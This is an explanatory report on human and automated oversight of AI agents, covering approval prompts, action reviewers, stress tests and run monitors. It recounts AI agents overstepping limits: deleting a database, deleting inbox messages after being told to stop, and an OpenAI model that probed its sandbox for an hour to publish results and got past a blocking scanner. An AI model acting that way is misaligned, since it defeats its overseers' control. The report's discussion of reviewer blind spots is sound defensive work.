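Capping actions instead of dollars helps when harm grows with the number of actions. A limit of 20 emails an hour would give the manufacturer time to notice a badly worded enquiry before it reached all 500 suppliers. But a limit of one deletion an hour would still have let the agent delete the PocketOS database. When even one mistake is unacceptable, the cap has to be zero, and the agent needs permission for each action.

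## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

The usual way to make an agent wait for permission is an approval prompt. When the model requests a tool call, the harness holds it and shows it to the operator, and the call runs only if the operator agrees. At PocketOS, such a prompt would have paused a deletion that took nine seconds.

The argument for approval is that the person who set the task knows what they wanted. An operator who reads "order one sample, $45" can refuse even if they never wrote a rule about samples. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms have independently adopted the same procedure, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, the person can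 confirm the action or take over and change its details.

The harness has to make the agent wait for approval, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming, and continued when told to stop.

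Supervision can help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, often because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the agent's path and overlooked the rest of the page, and they missed some actions because the screen changed too quickly.

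### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. It also describes a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

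The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the supplier agent's operator were asked to approve all 4,000 calls and refused harmful ones at the overall rate, they would stop one or two of the ten harmful calls.

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users is weak evidence of carelessness. With 10 harmful calls among 4,000, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.75%. Claude Code's users refuse a larger share than that reviewer would, but the rate doesn't show whether they refuse the right calls.

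The controlled study is stronger because every tester should have refused, and its sample is large enough to give a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The main uncertainty is how well the study represents real operators. Someone protecting their own customer database has more to lose than a tester in a borrowed environment, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

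Anthropic does not define "clearly dangerous" or list the commands, but its automated reviewer blocked 89% of them, so most were probably recognisable as dangerous. Anthropic also does not describe the testers' experience in detail. The text calls them professional testers, while the chart caption calls them paid developers (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

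The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have approved so many. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the fall may have occurred because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

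Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support making its automated reviewer the default. Willison accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the reviewer defeats hidden instructions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This is compatible with its results if such reviews are rare enough that users pay proper attention to them.

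Data from real use gives some evidence that people miss dangerous actions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Because it covers only flagged sessions, this figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, and some of the actions may have run under a standing permission without a prompt. In addition, 62% of users have at some point switched off approval prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

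### What independent studies found

People did much better in Yan's experiment. Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They were selective, with only 21% approving a public post about the user's travels but 88% approving a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that fairly harmless call, they blocked 68% of the other six.

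Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the better result. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session lasted about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. A real operator might see hundreds of routine requests between bad ones. The unwanted actions were also mild, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, so the 59.6% does not measure how often people catch dangerous commands.

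Setting rules in advance protected people less than expected. Another 35 participants set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants had explicitly approved 133. They nevertheless felt as much in control as the other participants.

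Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar mismatch between confidence and performance. They gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the available checks. The programmers fixed 28% of these hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewing finished code is harder than refusing an obviously dangerous command, but the results show that an operator's confidence is a poor measure of how well they checked.

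Seeing the agent fail helped the programmers catch hidden faults, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Survey responses suggest that developers often pay little attention to approval prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These figures are self-reported and probably overstate how careful respondents are.

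Developers who review their agents' code carefully do not reliably review the agents' actions with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% compared with 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since frequent users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

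### Do experienced users supervise better, or less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user.

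Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with users moving from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both interpretations fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without interruption.

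Anthropic lists other possible explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction, and Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users may not have changed the setting. The figures are also averages, so they don't show that the people who stopped approving actions are the same people who interrupt more.

In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the study did not measure how many. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom more often approved actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

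The evidence shows that people check less before actions and intervene somewhat more during them, but it doesn't establish that this catches more harm. Anthropic's data came from interactive sessions, in which the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. During a weekend run, an operator who is asleep cannot interrupt the agent.

### Fewer checkpoints, in better places

Requiring approval for every call is impractical on a long run. At ten seconds per decision, 4,000 calls would take the supplier agent's operator about 11 hours. If the operator left on Friday evening, the agent would wait at its next call until Monday.

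Requesting approval for every action might be less safe than requesting it for only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the harness requested approval for 64% of a set of hard cases, 42% of the dangerous actions got through. When it requested approval for all of them, 57% got through. The increase follows directly from the assumption that the reviewer tires, so the simulation illustrates the argument for fewer prompts but does not test it on people.

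Yan's experiment partly tested this, with a less encouraging result. In a third group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, and people decided on the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. They approved 46% of the unwanted actions, slightly more than the 40% among people who saw all 18 actions. An 11-minute session leaves little time for fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after hundreds of prompts. But it suggests that operators can't count on people to read requests carefully just because there are fewer of them.

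The strongest reason to place checkpoints selectively is that few actions need one. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, though it had limited context. At that rate, the supplier agent would make 32 irreversible calls over the weekend. An agent that emails hundreds of suppliers would have a much higher share, but most of its page loads would still need no approval.

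*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions, and logging with a later check for low-risk browsing. It says operators should decide in advance how much oversight to require for payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and messages to outsiders. Deletions belong on this list because the damage can be permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss.

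Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Among those who had interrupted agents for using too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when usage exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the rest. A harness can detect an unusual cost by itself, but it usually has to rely on the model to notice an ambiguous instruction.

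### Reviewing the plan

People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This gap doesn't measure how well people spot danger, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one for being too elaborate or missing the point. Still, the higher rate suggests that people read plans, and a misunderstanding is easy to correct at that stage.

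Developers already start supervising at the configuration and planning stage, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). But an agent can depart from its plan, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that even experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who had approved an action expecting one thing, but the agent did something else.

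The harness can reduce this risk by comparing each call with the approved plan. If the plan includes one small machine, the harness can allow it without another prompt and ask before allowing a second. The operator then has to judge only the calls that depart from the plan.

Checking an agent's work partway through a task can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, either at selected points during the task or only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study measured time and preference, so it supports checking before an error spreads but doesn't show that people catch more dangerous actions.

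### What a request should say

Like a transcript, an approval prompt that shows only a command doesn't show the command's effects, so the reviewer has to guess them. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an ordinary-looking command to build a program also reads the user's private login key, because one of the program's components is malicious.

A request should therefore state what will change, who will receive it, what it will cost, and whether anyone can undo it. When the supplier agent tries to rent its large machines, a poor prompt would read "Allow rent_machines?" A better one would read "Rent five large machines for $20 an hour, with no end time. Cost by Monday at 9 a.m.: $1,160. Budget left: $193.60." The second takes a few seconds longer to read, but the reader is unlikely to miss that the rental has no end time and would exceed the budget by Monday.

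The harness should build this text from the call's arguments and a price list. A summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's misunderstanding, and an attacker who had influenced the agent could make a harmful action look harmless. Where the effects are hard to predict, the harness can run the command on a temporary copy of the files and show the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds changes back until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, users made fewer decisions than with the usual prompts, and the agents succeeded just as often.

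People may also pay more attention when they are shown something concrete. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve dangerous commands or access to secrets without close review. Careful people may be more likely to inspect changes, so this link does not prove that showing the changes makes anyone more careful.

A refusal needs to be just as clear. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. If the operator refuses a request for five large machines and the agent thinks only the number was rejected, it may ask for four next.

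Operators can test their own approval checkpoints with Anthropic's method. The harness can occasionally ask the reviewer to approve a dangerous action, which it would never run even if approved, and record the reviewer's decision. Twenty such tests would give only a rough miss rate, but they would be enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything.

### When nobody answers

The participants in these experiments were all at their screens, but over a weekend a request may wait for hours. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent should do if nobody answers. If the action can't be undone, the agent should treat no answer as a refusal. The agent can put the request aside and continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

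For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action proceeds unless the user cancels it. This works when someone is at their desk, but when nobody is watching, such as overnight, it amounts to automatic approval. An unattended harness should therefore use it only for reversible actions that are also cheap and stay inside the company.

The manufacturer could set up the supplier run with these checkpoints:

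| Checkpoint | What the operator sees | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run starts | The plan, including one small machine for $5.80, the text of the price enquiry and the list of recipients | The run does not start |
| Before any other rental | Size, number, end time and total cost | The agent continues with the small machine |
| Before a different email or a new recipient | The full text and address | The draft waits until Monday |
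| Before a purchase or an agreement | The supplier, the amount and the commitment | The harness refuses |
| Before replacing the company's price file | The changed prices and the location of the backup | The new file stays separate from the old one |

Most decisions come on Friday, while the operator is still at work, and the last can wait until Monday. One approval covers up to 500 identical enquiries, which avoids repeated prompts but makes it important to read the text closely. The limit of 20 emails an hour limits the harm if the operator misses a mistake.

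The page loads and scripts between these checkpoints would still run without a person approving them. A script that deletes the wrong folder would not trigger a checkpoint unless the harness first detected the danger.

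## How well do automated reviewers judge an action before it runs?

An action reviewer is an automated check that allows or blocks a tool call before the harness runs it. It works equally well at any hour, so it can check the thousands of scripts and page loads that nobody has time to approve. Some reviewers apply fixed rules, while others use a second AI model to judge whether the user would want the action.

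### Fixed rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) divides a rule into a trigger, a check and a response. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is any money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to wait for the user's confirmation. The agent can send the money to the user's son Bob at once, but has to wait if Bob is a new employee. Checking a rule takes milliseconds and gives the same answer every time.

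In a test with 25 kinds of risky programming request, such rules stopped more than 90% of the unsafe programs. However, the researchers had written the rules from detailed descriptions of those same risks, so the result doesn't show how well the rules handle risks that nobody described. The rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless after reading them.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every tool call that no rule allows, whereas a list of forbidden actions lets through anything its author did not foresee. A rule can cover the arguments as well as the tool, so the manufacturer could allow the supplier agent to rent one small machine with an end time before Monday. The harness would then block a request for five large machines even if nobody had foreseen that mistake, but it would also block any harmless call that the rules did not anticipate.

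To reduce this problem, Progent has a model write the rules for each task and propose changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary code then compares the old and new rules. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while those that add permissions need approval, which was the case for only 6% of changes.

Progent cut the success rate of attacks that use hidden instructions from 39.9% to 1.0% in one set of tests, even though the researchers automatically approved every request for wider permissions. Fixed rules work well against these attacks. Forwarding someone's inbox to a stranger, for example, requires a recipient that the task never mentioned. Fixed rules may not stop an overeager agent from misusing a permission that the task does require, such as by deleting the wrong file in a folder it has to tidy. Shi and colleagues warn that users can weaken the protection by approving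 rules that are too broad.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Whether an agent is using a permitted tool as the user intended depends on context, which a second model can weigh. The best-documented example of this kind of review is Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts. By November 2026, Anthropic had made it the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

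Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. The harness immediately runs read-only tools and calls that match the user's narrow standing permissions. It also allows changes to files inside the project folder, because users can review the edits through version control. The reviewer judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the start of child agents. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer.

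The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer therefore often lacks the facts. If an agent cancels a job called "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. Even so, Anthropic found that adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at judging overeager actions.

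The review has up to two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, the model reasons through the same information before making the final decision. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
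| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. The first stage alone would wrongly refuse about 340 of the supplier agent's 4,000 calls.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person must approve actions again. If the session has no interface for asking a person, the run ends. The limit is needed because every new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts resemble one another and so are not independent.

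The limit of 20 refusals could also interrupt a long run that is going fairly well. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would wrongly refuse about 16 of the supplier agent's calls over the weekend. If it also caught eight of the agent's ten harmful calls, the total of 24 would exceed the limit, and the agent would have to stop and wait for a person before Monday.

### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

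The false alarm rate is fairly precise, at least for the Anthropic employees whose calls made up the sample. The 17% miss rate is much less so, because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a small sample is the Wilson interval:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the observed rate (9/52, or 0.173), n is the number of cases (52), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.196 ± 0.102, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

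The interval is also valid only if the 52 cases are typical. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing, and an automated reviewer might well find those harder to spot.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Better detection of dangerous commands would not fix such mistakes. The supplier agent's instruction that it "may rent cloud machines to speed up the work" is similarly vague, and a reviewer could easily treat it as permission to rent five large ones.

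In the August 2026 study, which had a larger sample, Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. Its 11% miss rate falls within the March interval, so the two results don't show that the reviewer improved. The commands were also easier to judge than an overeager step that partly fits the request. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this test, so it's unclear how much harmless work the same reviewer would have refused.

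A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, provides better evidence of improvement. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the revised reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These facts about the environment can come from the harness, so the reviewer gets useful context without relying on the agent's account.

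Auto mode also did better in real use, though this evidence is less conclusive. Among the flagged sessions mentioned earlier, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious unrequested harm, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users may choose different modes for different kinds of work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole gap.

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack each of several models 720 times using hidden instructions. No attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but the reviewer had very little to prevent, since only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. The same test shows a reviewer's effect more clearly for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's own reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

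That reviewer is a separate agent that judges only requests to act outside Codex's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved all but seven of the other 720, and after four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue. On artificial cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewer missed 9.7%, which is close to Anthropic's 11% on a different test. Neither percentage includes harmful actions that never reach a reviewer. OpenAI lists this among Auto-review's limits and advises operators to combine it with a well-designed sandbox and monitoring.

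### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, clean up stored files, delete branches of code or restart services. The user's aim was always clear, but the request could leave open which items to change, how many, or how risky the change was. The agent took 253 actions that changed the simulated systems.

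| Actions | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer judged | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped the reviewer | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

A gap in coverage explains part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often changed the system by editing a file in the project folder, and auto mode let such edits through unreviewed. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses, but leaving them out lowers the miss rate only from 81% to 70%, so most of the difference must have another cause.

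Ambiguity is probably the main reason automated reviewers misjudge actions. If a user asks an agent to cancel "my job", the reviewer has to know which job is theirs, but the harness has withheld the tool results that might show this. Ji and colleagues found that the reviewer rarely flagged the deletion of a single, precisely named branch, even when it was the wrong one, but scrutinised deletions of several at once more closely. It seems to have reacted to the size of an action without checking whether the user had authorised that particular target. In production systems, which serve real users, the reviewer was stricter but still inaccurate, blocking 35% of harmless actions and missing 75% of harmful ones.

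The two tests also defined harm differently. For each request, Ji and colleagues listed the items the agent was allowed to change and counted a change to anything else as harmful, so cancelling a colleague's unimportant test job would count as much as deleting live data. Someone had objected to each of Anthropic's 52 cases. An ordinary-looking action on the wrong target counts as a miss in the stress test, but would have entered Anthropic's sample only if someone had noticed it.

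Mistakes in applying the definition matter much less. Ji and colleagues used a model to label the actions and compared 50 of its labels with a person's. Reversing all six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that stating the permitted scope in the request makes such a test easier, because the agent can read its limits from the text instead of inferring them. That is a good reason for operators to state the scope, since a list of permitted jobs or files gives the agent and the reviewer something definite to compare an action with.

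The stress test used one agent model, ran each request once and examined the reviewer as it was in April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer's default model and given it more context, so the 81% failure rate describes an earlier version. Ji and colleagues caution against applying their results to ordinary work. An operator can use the 17% as a rough estimate for overreach that people notice, and the 81% as a warning about vague requests.

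Reviewers can also be too strict. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a study by Serdar and Mertayak in which models reviewing proposed actions were far more likely to hold up authorised work than to allow unsafe work. Operators therefore need to measure both error rates on their agent's own tasks.

### Harm that the command does not show

An automated reviewer, like a person reading an approval prompt, may be unable to tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another, because a separate file defines what "clean" means.

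One test used 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command started a tool that destroyed a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. With a version of auto mode that used an OpenAI model as its reviewer, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A stricter reviewer that read the whole conversation reduced this to 17.6%, but it also blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless versions.

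The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container and records which files it changes, which sensitive files it reads and which connections it attempts. The reviewer judges a short report of these effects. If it approves, the container keeps the changes; otherwise, the system restores the earlier state. With Caper, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 7.8%, and the system blocked only 1.0% of their harmless counterparts. The container added about half a second to each approved command.

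This works because observing an action's effects gives the reviewer a reason to approve harmless actions. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

The method suits scripts that change local files. It can't safely test sending an email or renting cloud resources, because restoring a container does not recall the email or refund the charge. Caper therefore disables network access during the trial. A tool that behaves differently on a later run could also escape detection, and the tests did not include an attacker who had adapted to the system.

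### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A reviewer with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate would block 83 of the harmful actions and about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About one in 49 blocked actions would be harmful.

The proportion depends heavily on how often agents attempt something harmful:

| Harmful actions per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
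|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 833 (the rate in Rahman and colleagues' audit) | 691 | 142 | 3,997 | 15% |
| 2,500 (the rate in the supplier example) | 2,075 | 425 | 3,990 | 34% |

In the first row, halving the false alarm rate would improve the proportion from one in 49 to one in 25, while halving the miss rate would improve it only to one in 45.

How much of a problem 4,000 false alarms are depends on who handles them. In auto mode, most only make the agent retry once. If every alarm went to a person, they would soon develop approval fatigue. It is therefore better to let the reviewer refuse actions by itself and alert a person only after repeated refusals or an attempt at an especially serious action.

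At a 17% miss rate, an automated reviewer lets through about one harmful action in six. If an operator then feels safe enough to let agents take six times as many actions without human review, about as many harmful actions would occur as before.

### Which actions need a fixed limit

An action needs a fixed limit when a single occurrence would be unacceptable and the operator can describe it in advance. Examples are deleting a live database or its backups, changing the action log, widening the agent's own permissions, and sending customer data to an unapproved address. Even a 1% miss rate would be too high for these actions.

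The safest place to limit what an agent can do is its credential. If the PocketOS agent's key had not allowed deletion, the command would have failed however it was worded and whatever a reviewer decided. A rule in the harness is next best, though it can miss an action hidden inside a script.

Written guidance to a reviewer is a weaker control than a deny rule in an organisation's managed settings. According to Anthropic, a developer's exception in auto mode can override the organisation's softer blocking rules. A deny rule blocks the action before it reaches the reviewer, and developers can't override it.

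Some companies combine auto mode with fixed limits. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban commands that delete whole folders. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the business software company Gusto turns auto mode off for production infrastructure and checks every call by hand. These customer stories, published by Anthropic, include no failure rates, but in all three, the firmest limits apply to actions that are hard to undo.

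For the supplier run, the manufacturer could divide the work like this:

| Action | Fixed limit | What the reviewer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Rent machines | One small machine with an end time; anything else needs a person | Whether the programs on it serve the task |
| Send emails | Approved text and addresses only; 20 an hour | Nothing, because any other email needs a person |
| Change files | No access to backups or to the company's current price file | Changes inside the working folder, including edits |
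| Send data to websites | Supplier sites only; no access to customer records | Whether a form asks for prices or places an order |
| Run scripts | No access to cloud, email or payment keys | The script's effects in an isolated copy |

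## What does watching the whole run add?

An action reviewer judges one tool call at a time, so it can approve every step of a run that ends badly. A run monitor is an automated system that judges the whole sequence of actions, usually while the agent is still working.

Suppose the supplier agent reads in the company's price file that one supplier gives a confidential 18% discount. An hour later, it fills in a rival supplier's quotation form and asks whether the rival can beat 18%. A reviewer could reasonably allow both steps, because the task requires the price file and the form is only a request for a price. But together, the steps reveal one supplier's terms to another. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would be unlikely to notice, because it doesn't receive the results of earlier calls.

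Similarly, when an agent is refused and tries another route, each attempt can look like ordinary troubleshooting. A monitor has to see the earlier refusals to recognize that the agent is still pursuing something it isn't allowed to do.

### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026, during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method. It had been told to post results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, which asked entrants to publish on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in it, found one and published the method.

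OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. One of those came from another AI agent, running Claude Opus 4.7.

In the second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model found a way past it. The model described this openly in both its comments to the user and its reasoning.

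The conflicting instructions might explain why the model tried to publish, but not why it spent an hour trying to get around its sandbox. That hour also gave a run monitor far more time to respond than it would have had at PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it to a limited group, the company turned the incidents into tests, trained the model further, made long sessions easier for users to inspect, and added a run monitor. The monitor checks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

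OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions (actions against its user's or developer's intentions). OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions and that the ones they missed were all low-severity.

OpenAI did not publish the number of replays, the miss rate or the false alarm rate. The model also didn't necessarily attempt the same action again, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild the original conditions exactly. A replay in which the model behaves well doesn't test whether the monitor would have caught the original action. And because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to such incidents, the test is weak evidence of how well they work against new kinds of failure.

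The severity ratings are debatable too. In one missed case, the model issued a command to end every program it had permission to end on its machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. In another, the model explored other live machines without good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. Both cases look minor judged by the damage done, but the first looks much worse judged by what the agent attempted.

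In the several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had made the first version deliberately cautious and was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which can disrupt a long run. If a monitor checked the supplier agent every half hour for 58 hours, and each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false pause would be 69%.

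What happens after an action is flagged depends on how the operator runs the agent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, may interrupt legitimate long-running tasks. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a request to review the flagged action. A task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops, so the manufacturer could lose the whole weekend to a false alarm at midnight on Friday.

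### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Having a strong model read every step of every run is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a layered system that reserves the expensive work for suspicious runs.

The first layer is a set of activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more capable and more expensive than the last. The investigators check tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

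In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 runs are harmful. The initial check flags 19 of the harmful runs and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, and an investigator then examines only those 117. The investigator catches 90% of the harmful runs it examines and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, so it catches about 17 harmful runs and raises about two false alarms. If it examined all 1,000 runs, it would catch 18 harmful runs but raise about 20 false alarms.

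Layered monitoring therefore saves most of the cost and removes most of the false alarms, but it misses a few more harmful runs. The cheap first check needs a very low miss rate because no later check can catch a harmful run that it lets through.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, though this varies substantially between workloads. If the supplier agent spent $60 on model usage, monitoring would add about $12. OpenAI has not published error rates for the layers.

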